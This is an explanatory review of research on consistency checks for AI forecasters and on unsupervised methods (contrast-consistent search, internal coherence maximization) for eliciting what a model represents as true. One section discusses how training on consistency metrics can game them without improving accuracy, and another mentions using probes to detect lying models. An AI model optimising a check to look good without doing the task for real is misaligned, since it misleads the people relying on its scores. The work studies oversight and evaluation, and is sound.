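
Fluri and colleagues devised a separate score for each rule, so there was no good way to compare a breach of Bayes's rule with a breach of the negation rule. Paleka and colleagues measured every kind of inconsistency in the same unit, money, using the idea behind the Dutch book argument.

Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning a presidential election and gives the Republicans 60% as well. If we treat these forecasts as prices, the forecaster will pay $0.60 for a ticket that is worth $1 if the Democrats win, and $0.60 for a similar ticket on the Republicans. An arbitrageur, someone who profits from inconsistent prices, sells the forecaster one of each and collects $1.20. Only one party can win, so the arbitrageur pays out at most $1 and keeps at least $0.20. (If a third candidate wins, the arbitrageur keeps the whole $1.20.)

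The actual metric uses a logarithmic market maker, a trader whose price shifts as others trade with it, so nobody can sell it endless tickets at $0.60. Someone who moves the price of an event from p to q earns log(q/p) dollars if the event happens and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. In the election example, the most profitable strategy is to move both prices from 0.6 to 0.5. The trade on the winning party loses log(0.6/0.5), or $0.182, and the trade on the losing party gains log(0.5/0.4), or $0.223, for a guaranteed profit of about $0.04.

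Because of the logarithm, the metric penalizes inconsistency more heavily when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a claim and its negation miss the required total of 1 by 0.1 and yield a profit of about $0.01. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 miss it by the same amount but yield nearly $0.06. This seems right, since giving an event a 1% chance is a much stronger claim than giving it an 11% chance. Paleka and colleagues count a group of forecasts as a failure if the profit is at least $0.01.

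The researchers tested ten rules. Three concern negation, rewording and entailment, four concern combinations of claims with "and" and "or", and three involve conditional probabilities. For example, the chance that a party wins the presidency, multiplied by the chance that it wins the Senate if it wins the presidency, must equal the chance that it wins both. The base questions came from forecasting platforms and news articles and concerned events in mid-2024, after every model's training data ended. For most forecasters, the researchers used 500 groups of questions per rule. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the groups from the platforms and 52% of those from the news.

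### Do inconsistent forecasters forecast worse?

Because the answers were already known, Paleka and colleagues could compare each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. A correlation near 1 means that the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Correlation with Brier score, platform questions | The same, news questions |
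|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional probability, two steps | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "Or" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some checks predicted accuracy very well, but the simplest one correlated with it in the wrong direction on the news questions. A second metric, based on hypothesis testing, gave somewhat higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The forecasters were built on only eight models, and Paleka and colleagues warn that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general test of college-level knowledge, which included no forecasting, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score on the same two sets. The combined consistency metric did only a little better.

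The checks may differ so much partly because some are easy to pass by hedging. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 satisfies seven of the ten rules, including negation and rewording. It fails the conditional rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, as well as the two-step version and one of the rules about "or". These three checks had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions, and two of them were among the top three on the platform questions. With so few forecasters this may be a coincidence, but it makes sense that a check is more informative when a forecaster can't pass it by hedging.

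AI forecasters have become much better since these experiments. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots on the same questions, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026 they led by 0.26 points, which could easily be chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, although that comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024. A person who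 reviews an AI forecast today usually has no better opinion to compare it with, which is the situation the checks were designed for.

Consistency hasn't kept up with accuracy. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a search engine and asked it questions from ForecastBench, along with the negation of each and other related questions. Its forecasts were fairly accurate, with a Brier score of 0.152, but the probabilities it gave to an event and its negation typically added up to about 0.2 more or less than 1.

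Andrews and Sarkar audited fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. They then asked for the probability of each of the 14 events made up of one, two or three of the ranges, using a separate session for each event. A computer program found the combination of bets, with a total stake of $1, that guaranteed the largest profit. In one set of answers, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two together. Someone who bets a third of a dollar on each range and a third of a dollar against the two together makes just over one cent whatever happens.

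The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 20 cents means that some of the model's probabilities would have to move by at least 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but they ranked the models in a similar order (rank correlation 0.91). The training data of several models may have covered the period, which could inflate the correlation, since a model that has memorized the outcomes will be both accurate and coherent.

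The researchers also varied how they questioned GPT-OSS-120B. When they put all 14 questions into one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. An examiner who wants to find contradictions should therefore ask each question in a separate session, as ordinary users do without meaning to. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt increased incoherence. It rose as much as tenfold when the person asking mentioned feeling optimistic or having a gut feeling of about 70%, and it also rose significantly when the prompt mentioned a phone battery at 70%.

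### What happens when developers train on the checks?

All these correlations come from forecasters that nobody had trained to pass the tests. Training a model directly for consistency might make it more consistent without making it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues raise this concern, and their failed attempt to make forecasts more accurate by removing inconsistencies supports it. Their forecaster asked itself a related question, then replaced its first answer with the consistent prices an arbitrageur would move to. It became more consistent on the rules used to correct it, but not reliably on the other rules. Fluri and colleagues had found something similar when they told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both. Strong violations of negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations under rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

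Yuan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence, because they compared several ways of repairing the same GPT-5.1 forecasts. In their method, a smaller model reads a group of related questions with GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning, then revises the forecasts. They trained this model to be accurate, consistent and close to the original forecasts. They then removed parts of the method or replaced it with something simpler. The last column covers sets of exclusive outcomes whose probabilities must add up to 1.

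| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Same, without training for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Same, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten runs of GPT-5.1 | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 asked to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

The last repair removed every violation and made the forecasts worse. Training for consistency made no detectable difference to accuracy, since the first two rows differ by an amount well within chance. Accuracy depended much more on whether the model could read the reasoning behind each forecast, which gave it some basis for deciding which of two conflicting numbers to trust. Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts removed every contradiction but improved accuracy only slightly.

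Training for accuracy does seem to bring some consistency with it. The training in the second row halved violations without rewarding consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning on forecasting questions reduced a small model's violations of Paleka and colleagues' ten rules by 15% overall, but violations of the negation rule rose by 46%.

The correlation would therefore probably disappear if forecasters were trained on the metric. A forecaster's consistency score is evidence of its accuracy as long as the score is a by-product of what the forecaster knows. Once a developer optimises the score, a good result may show only that the optimisation worked. Improvements on one rule often fail to carry over to others, so an examiner can test the forecaster on rules kept out of training. Paleka and colleagues also suggest using an adversary to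 look for checks a forecaster is likely to fail.

### Why nobody can check everything

An obvious response to gaming is to test all of a forecaster's credences together, which catches contradictions that separate checks miss. To show that the credences are coherent, one has to find probabilities for all the possible outcomes that reproduce every credence. This is possible for small sets, and Andrews and Sarkar did it. Each stock-day in their basic test has only four possible outcomes, so four consecutive days have 4⁴ = 256. But n unrelated yes-or-no claims have 2ⁿ possible outcomes, so thirty claims already have more than a billion.

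Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, proved that deciding whether a set of credences is coherent is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Part of the proof is that if all the credences are 1, they are coherent exactly when all the claims can be true together, and deciding that is the original NP-complete problem. Checking coherence stays hard even if each claim mentions at most two basic facts, a restriction that makes the version without probabilities easy.

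The proof that coherence is hard to check uses a colouring puzzle. Some dots in a network are joined by lines, and each dot must be coloured red, green or blue so that joined dots always differ. Deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete. Suppose a forecaster gives each dot a 1/3 chance of being each colour, and is certain that no dot has two colours and that no two joined dots match. If the puzzle has a solution, these credences are coherent, because we can take that solution and the two others made by rotating its colours, and give each a probability of 1/3. If the puzzle has no solution, no possible outcome fits what the forecaster is certain of, so the credences are incoherent. A quick test for coherence would therefore decide quickly whether the puzzle has a solution. Credences about conditional probabilities are just as hard to check.

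The result concerns the worst case, and Georgakopoulos and colleagues also found easier cases. If each claim links at most two basic facts and the links never form a loop, a computer can check the whole set efficiently. Forecasts about elections, interest rates and wars are unlikely to meet these conditions. A forecaster can pass every check on small groups of related claims while its probabilities as a whole are incoherent. Suppose it gives each of three rival candidates a 40% chance of winning. Any two of these add up to 80%, which is allowed, so the error only shows when all three are added together and the total is 120%. Someone who notices this can sell the forecaster a ticket on each candidate for 40 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if that candidate wins. The forecaster spends $1.20 and gets back at most $1.

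Adding questions can never reduce the profit that the forecaster's mistakes guarantee, and often increases it. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks, the sixteen questions about both stocks together added 0.24 cents per dollar to the profit from the questions about each stock alone. That is more than the 0.21 cents the model lost on average in the basic test with one stock.

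## How does contrast-consistent search look for truth inside a model?

Checking a model's answers for consistency catches mistakes only when two answers contradict each other. Burns and colleagues instead looked for the right answer in the model's activations, reasoning that representing what is true helps a model predict many kinds of text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses a list of yes-no questions and a model's activations to train a probe that can answer new questions, without using labels or the model's own replies.

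### From a question to two lists of numbers

Contrast-consistent search turns each question into a contrast pair, two texts with opposite answers. For the review "I loved this movie.", both texts include the question of whether the sentiment is positive or negative, but one ends in "positive" and the other in "negative". Any two mutually exclusive answers work. The method relies on exactly one text in each pair being right, but it doesn't use labels showing which one.

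A model processes a text in a series of stages called layers. The researchers usually record the activations at the end of the text in the last layer. This gives a list of 1,024 numbers per text for UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, and 4,096 for GPT-J, a model trained only to predict text. φ(x⁺) denotes the list from the text with the first answer, and φ(x⁻) denotes the list from the text with the second.

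The two lists differ because one text is right and the other wrong, but also because the texts end in different words. The difference in wording is probably much the larger of the two, and it is useless. To remove it, the researchers average the activations of all the texts with the first answer and subtract this average, μ⁺, from each of them. They do the same with the second answer:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

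For example, an activation might be 10 for texts ending in "yes" and −10 for texts ending in "no", plus 1 if the text is true and minus 1 if it is false. The possible values are 11, 9, −9 and −11, so splitting them at zero would only detect the word "yes". If the right answer is yes for half of the questions, the average is 10 for the "yes" texts and −10 for the "no" texts. Subtracting each group's average leaves 1 for every true text and −1 for every false one.

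The subtraction works less well if one answer is right much more often than the other. Suppose the right answer is yes for nine questions in ten. The averages become 10.8 and −10.8, because most "yes" texts are now true and most "no" texts false. For a typical question, the true text is now at 0.2 and the false one at −0.2. The gap between them has shrunk from 2 to 0.4, which a little noise could hide. If the right answer were always yes, the gap would vanish. Burns and colleagues avoided this by balancing their datasets, but balancing requires labels. In practice, imbalance doesn't always lower accuracy. When Canavan and colleagues trained CCS probes only on correct solutions to arithmetic problems, accuracy fell well below that of balanced training. Probes trained only on incorrect solutions did as well as with balanced data or better, which surprised them, since the same argument applies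 there.

### The probe and its two losses

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here θ is the list of weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns 0 into 0.5, large positive totals into numbers near 1 and large negative totals into numbers near 0. Burns and colleagues interpret p(x) as the probability that the text is true. An ordinary probe would adjust θ and b until p(x) matched the labels. CCS has no labels, so it uses the negation rule instead. For each pair, the consistency loss is

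[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe can achieve this by giving every text a probability of 0.5, which is a degenerate solution. The researchers therefore add a confidence loss,

min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

which is zero when at least one of the two probabilities is zero. This loss has a degenerate solution of its own, since a probe that gives every text a probability of 0 also minimizes it. The total loss is the sum of the two, averaged over all the pairs. This is what it comes to for one pair:

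| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total loss is zero only when the two probabilities are (1, 0) or (0, 1). A probe that ignores the texts does best by giving every text a probability of 0.4, for a loss of 0.20.

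Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that lower the loss. The researchers do this ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss, which again takes no labels. To answer a question, they average the two estimates that the first answer is right:

p̃ = ½ [p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, this is ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. It is above 0.5, so the probe picks the first answer.

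The average is above 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻). Fry, Fallows and colleagues (*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, 2023) point out that the prediction therefore depends only on whether θ · (φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) is positive. The constant b cancels out, and so does everything the representations of the two texts have in common. A probe that gives both texts a high probability, say 0.9 and 0.8, is inconsistent, but it still gives an answer, which may well be right.

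### Two groups without names

The pairs (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) have the same loss but lead to opposite answers, with averages of 0.85 and 0.15. If the activations in each pair are exact negatives, reversing the sign of every weight in θ swaps the two probabilities in each pair and leaves the loss unchanged. CCS can therefore sort texts into two groups, but it can't determine which group is true.

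Burns and colleagues suggest a conjunction test that could, in principle, settle which of the two labellings is correct, provided that the model represents the truth of statements joined by "and". For their reported scores, they measured the accuracy of both labellings on the test questions and used the higher one.

Later researchers, including Fry and colleagues and Wen and colleagues, have mostly kept to this shortcut. Canavan and colleagues choose the direction with the higher AUROC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random true example above a random false one. The labels help only a little, since they settle a single yes-or-no choice per test, and someone who knew the answers to a couple of dozen questions could make that choice quite reliably. But it means that no probe can score below 50%. A probe that is right 25% of the time gets a score of 75%, so the fair comparison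 for CCS is with other probes scored with the same use of labels, rather than with random guessing.

### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models from 2019 to 2021 on ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting news stories by topic, choosing the ending of a story and answering yes-no questions about a passage. They took 1,000 examples from most datasets, using 60% for training and 40% for testing, and worded each question in about nine ways.

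The researchers compared CCS with two other methods. Zero-shot prompting asks the model a question without giving examples and takes the more probable answer. They calibrated it by shifting the threshold until the model gave each answer half of the time, which raised its accuracy by about five points. The second method, a supervised probe, reads the same activations as CCS but learns from the labels, so it shows roughly how accurate a probe on those activations could be.

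| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The mean leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat direct questioning by four points on average, and more than half of that advantage came from T5. CCS was 12.5 points below the supervised probe, so the activations held a good deal of information that it missed. It was also less sensitive to wording, with a standard deviation in accuracy across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for zero-shot prompting.

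Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by putting a series of questions with absurd answers before each real question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is only thin evidence that a probe can find the right answer in a model that no longer gives it, because the other models hardly reacted to the prefix. A prefix with correct answers also had a similar effect, so the strange format may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy, rather than any tendency to imitate the falsehoods. CCS held up on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the question. On activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as zero-shot accuracy did.

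A test on a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in blanks is better evidence that CCS does more than recover the model's reply. The inputs were Amazon reviews with no blanks to fill, and the proposed answer was in the middle of the text instead of at the end. The model's output in this setting has little to do with the question. The best zero-shot method the researchers could devise reached 71.6% accuracy, while CCS reached 93.7%.

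CCS could have learned something peculiar to each dataset, such as which answer is usually right. To test this, Burns and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tried it on the others. Most did about as well as probes trained on the dataset they were tested on. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other tasks, slightly better than the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same task. However, the researchers recomputed the averages μ⁺ and μ⁻ for each new dataset, so the probe needs a batch of unlabelled questions from that dataset before it can answer any of them.

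The researchers acknowledged that CCS can work only if a single direction in the activations separates true texts from false ones. For that, the model must be able to evaluate whether a text is true, and must actually do so when processing it. Nobody knows exactly when models do this. The questions also need clear-cut answers. The researchers hoped CCS could help detect lies, but they had no models that lied on purpose to test it on.

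### Does the consistency rule do the work?

Burns and colleagues tried keeping the contrast pairs and dropping the loss that CCS uses to look for consistency. They subtracted the two lists of activations in each pair, used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences varied most, and sorted the questions by which side of zero they fell on. This method's mean accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Another method, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, reached 70.2%. The researchers put the standard error of such averages at no more than about 0.8 points, so the CCS loss improved accuracy little, if at all.

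The method's success therefore seems to come mostly from the contrast pairs. The two texts in a pair differ in almost nothing except their final word and whether they are right. Once subtraction has removed the effect of the final word, truth is often the largest difference left, and any method that looks for large differences will find it.

PCA isn't free of consistency, though. Let X be the score of the first text in a pair along some direction, and Y the score of the second. The subtraction has made both average zero, so

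Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the scores lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A direction with the greatest variance thus tends to satisfy both CCS conditions, even though maximizing variance doesn't explicitly require them. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, credit this breakdown of the variance to Nora Belrose and colleagues.

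Schouten and Bloem also tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately. They trained probes on the activations of the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model with both terms or only one, and averaged the accuracy over 30 random starts.

| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
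| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

On these datasets, the method works almost as well without the consistency loss, but it needs the confidence loss. Burns and colleagues had added the confidence loss only to rule out the answer 0.5. Schouten and Bloem tested whether that was its only role by ruling out 0.5 in another way. They fixed the length of θ and removed every direction in which the activations didn't vary at all. Accuracy with the consistency loss alone stayed between 58% and 74%.

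Their explanation is that the activations vary very little in many directions. Along such a direction, every text gets a probability close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to about 1 and the consistency loss is tiny, even though the direction carries no information. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and truth often happens to lie along one of these. (Their probes have no constant b, so the scores average zero and a probe can't classify every text as false.) They argue that one should look for relative consistency, meaning a direction in which the two scores in a pair cancel out much more than the spread of the scores would suggest. They turned this into an eigenvalue problem, which a computer can solve exactly with no random starting point, and got about the same accuracy as CCS.

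Their method also ranks all the other directions, which helps explain some of CCS's failures. On the COPA dataset, where the task is to choose the likelier cause or effect of an event, CCS averaged 59% accuracy and its best run reached 68%. The top-ranked direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant. For example, after a man cuts into a queue, "I smiled at him" and "I confronted him" differ in mood as well as in plausibility. The second-ranked direction separated right answers from wrong ones with 70% accuracy. Any feature that takes opposite values in the two texts can satisfy the CCS loss as well as truth does, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues have proved a general version of this.

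Fry and colleagues reached a similar view of the loss by replacing it with a simpler one. Their loss combines how far apart the two texts in a pair lie along a direction with how far their midpoint lies from zero, and a parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance. At λ = 0, only the distance between the texts counts, and the method is almost the same as PCA. The probe was closest to the CCS probe when λ was above 0.9, where the midpoint counts most. The table below gives average accuracies on five datasets for activations from UnifiedQA, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo.

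| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 63.9% |
| CCS | 71.1% |
| PCA on the pair differences | 73.1% |
| Simpler loss, λ chosen for accuracy | 75.6% |
| Supervised | 86.7% |

PCA did better than CCS here, and the simpler loss did better still, but the researchers used labels to choose λ, so the simpler loss's lead is weak evidence in its favor. They conclude that CCS succeeds because of the contrast pairs, and that several losses would work.

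They also advise against interpreting the probe's outputs as probabilities. On BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions, CCS gave confident outputs on UnifiedQA's encoder and was right 52.3% of the time. On the decoder most of its outputs were close to 0.5, and it was right 97.8% of the time. (UnifiedQA's developers had included BoolQ in its training, which may explain the very high figure but not why the confidence points the wrong way.)

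### Twenty probes, or none

Random weights scored 63.9% in that comparison, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Roger (2023) had reported the same effect earlier in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He tested untrained probes with random weights on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90%. On some of these easy datasets, the random probes averaged 75%. They score this high partly because accuracy is measured under whichever labelling gives the better result, and partly because true and false pairs lie so far apart that an arbitrary direction picks up some of the difference. Burns replied in the comments that going from 75% to 95% still removes four out of five errors. That is a fair point, but the average lead over random probes in Fry and colleagues' table is only seven points.

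Roger then tested whether CCS finds a unique truth direction. He trained twenty probes in sequence, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, so that none could reuse an earlier probe's direction. Average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, the first probe reached 92% accuracy and the second 91%. Burns had argued that a language model contains only a few features that behave like truth, so a little extra information would be enough to pick out the right one. Roger took his result to mean that there are many candidates, and that it could be hard to tell which one corresponds to the model's beliefs.

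Burns disagreed. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with a thousand dimensions, many different planes will pass between them, and probes based on those planes will all sort the questions in the same way. The twenty directions would then reflect only one feature. Datasets on which all twenty probes score about 90% can't distinguish between these readings. Deciding between them would require testing whether the probes disagree on questions where truth and its rivals would give different answers.

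Roger found that on questions the probe hadn't seen in training, its loss was sometimes higher than 0.20, the loss of a probe that gives every text a probability of 0.4. It often assigned a high probability to both answers, or a low one to both, which broke the negation rule that its training had enforced. Its accuracy remained high because a prediction is correct whenever the right answer scores above the wrong one. Coherence was useful for finding a direction in the training data, but the probe's success on new questions didn't depend on being coherent there. Burns replied that he cares more about accurate groups than about the loss, and that the new questions can always be added to the training data because they don't need labels.

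### Later models and longer texts

Roger also found that CCS was fragile on GPT-J, the kind of model that most resembles later chatbots. Adding a remark such as "That's right!" after the proposed answer sometimes sharply reduced accuracy on the last layer, although a supervised probe still did well there. Such remarks did much less harm eight layers earlier. He suspects that the last layer of a text predictor keeps mostly what it needs to predict the next word. The remarks made no difference in UnifiedQA's encoder, which passes its results on to a decoder.

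The direction can also drift during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), CCS usually classified questions better than chance when the model had seen no earlier text. After a long conversation, it usually did worse than chance on questions related to that conversation, and it was unreliable even on general factual questions. A probe that does worse than chance has its two groups swapped, so someone who correctly identified the true group at the start may have to identify it again later.

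Wen and colleagues compared CCS with their own method, which searches for labels that a model can predict from one another. They favoured CCS by choosing the best layer and the better of the two labellings for each dataset, but it was still less accurate on all three. CCS scored 67.0% against 77.0% on checking solutions to school mathematics problems, 63.0% against 90.9% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and 53.0% against 68.0% on judging which of two assistant replies is better.

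## Can a model be trained on labels chosen only because they fit together?

Contrast-consistent search reads an answer from a model's activations and leaves the model unchanged. Wen and colleagues instead use coherence to train the model. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of true-or-false labels that follows simple logical rules and in which a base model can predict each label from the others. They then fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on these labels so that it labels new examples in the same way.

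### Scoring a set of labels

The score has two parts. The first is mutual predictability, the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each label after reading all the others. The second part counts contradictions. Let c(i, j) be 1 if the labels of examples i and j break a consistency constraint, and 0 if they don't:

contradictions = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i, j)

score = α × mutual predictability − contradictions

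The weight α starts at 50. For maths problems, the constraint is that two different answers to the same problem cannot both be true. For pairs of chatbot replies, it is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true.

Here are four claims about two sums, with four ways to label them. The probabilities are made up.

| Claim | Labels follow correctness | Labels follow length | Scrambled | All false |
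|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 20 = 37 and 37 + 5 = 42, so 17 + 25 = 42 | true | true | false | false |
| 17 + 25 = 32 | false | false | true | false |
| 6 × 14 = 84 | true | false | false | false |
| 6 × 10 = 60 and 6 × 4 = 14, so 6 × 14 = 74 | false | true | false | false |
| Probability of each label, given the other three | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Mutual predictability | 4 ln 0.9 = −0.42 | 4 ln 0.9 = −0.42 | 4 ln 0.5 = −2.77 | 4 ln 0.99 = −0.04 |

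If the labels follow correctness, a model that has read three of the claims with their labels can work out what "true" marks and predict the fourth label. The scrambled labels follow no pattern, so the model can only guess. Labels that follow length are as easy to predict as correct ones if the model notices that "true" goes with the longer claims, and then the score can't distinguish correctness from length. ICM therefore works only if the model picks up correctness more readily than any other pattern in the data. This is plausible for a base model, since people write "true" after correct claims much more often than after long ones.

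Labeling every claim false scores best, and the constraint doesn't rule that out. For pairs of replies, Wen and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the two opposite claims about each pair opposite labels. For sums, the method has to rely on the search not settling on all-false labels.

Mutual predictability has one clear advantage over contrast-consistent search, which doesn't identify which of its two groups is true. The labels in ICM are words whose meanings the model has already learned. If we swapped every label in the correctness column, the model would have to continue a text that calls correct sums false, and it would probably assign those labels lower probabilities. If each swapped label had a probability of 0.8, the set would score 4 ln 0.8 = −0.89, which is worse than −0.42.

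### Searching for the best set

Four claims can be labeled in only 2⁴ = 16 ways, but Wen and colleagues used between 2,048 and 2,560 training examples per benchmark, too many to try every set of labels. They instead built a set one label at a time with a version of simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as it goes on.

1. *Start.* Pick eight examples at random, give them random labels and repair any contradictions.
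2. *Propose.* Pick another example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable after reading the others.
3. *Repair.* If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent combination of labels for the two examples and keep the combination with the highest score.
4. *Accept or reject.* If the score rose, keep the change. If it fell, keep the change with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in the score and T is a temperature that starts at 10 and falls during the search.

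At the first step, when T is 10, the search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time. At step 100, when T is 1.8, it accepts the same change only about 6% of the time. The search tried two to four proposals for each example it labelled.

The search repairs contradictions before deciding whether to keep a new label, because a correct label may contradict several wrong ones already in the set. If the search scored the label straight away, it would often reject it. Repairing first gives the search a chance to change the wrong labels instead. The researchers added this step because maximizing the score alone left many contradictions. The weights may explain why. With α at 50, one contradictory pair lowers the score by 2 points (the sum counts it in both orders), and a rise of only 0.04 in mutual predictability is enough to offset that.

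Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy on one benchmark fell only moderately, because later steps corrected them. But starting with a random or zero-shot label on every example worked badly, because the search often got stuck. Starting with no labels also worked badly, because the model had no examples to show it what the task was.

### How good the labels were

Wen and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with Meta's Llama 3 base models. In GSM8K, the model judges whether a solution to a school maths problem is right, and in TruthfulQA, whether an answer repeats a common misconception. In Alpaca, it judges which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. In the last task, it picks which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table compares models fine-tuned on ICM labels with models fine-tuned on golden labels or on labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

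| Task | No examples or training | ICM labels | Golden labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per example) | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | about 65% | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

The researchers thought these results were too good to be true, so they repeated the experiments with a copy of the data that contained no labels. A co-author also reproduced the findings with separate code on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To check whether the models tolerate bad labels, they flipped some golden labels at random until the accuracy matched that of the ICM labels. Training on the flipped labels gave clearly worse results, perhaps because ICM's mistakes fit the model's own understanding of the task and so interfere less with training.

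The five people who judged the blog posts were right 60% of the time, but their labels never contradicted each other, so a check for contradictions would not have caught their mistakes. The ICM labels did better on this task because of what the model had learned about how men and women write.

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The training examples were too long to fit many in a prompt, so they fine-tuned the model instead. The model first labeled 5,000 pairs of replies. The researchers then split the pairs into groups, trained a copy of the model on all but one group, and had it relabel the remaining group. When labels conflicted, they went with the most confident one. They repeated this several times, trained a reward model (which scores replies) on the resulting labels, and used it to train the assistant by reinforcement learning.

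This assistant did about as well on average as one whose reward model was trained on high-quality human labels. It was better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and code. The reward model of Claude 4 Opus judged the comparison, so the results show which assistant that model rated higher. In announcing an earlier version, Wen and colleagues reported that an assistant based on the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the ICM reward model was less accurate than one trained on the same number of human labels. ICM can only bring out knowledge a model already has, while good human labels can also add to it.

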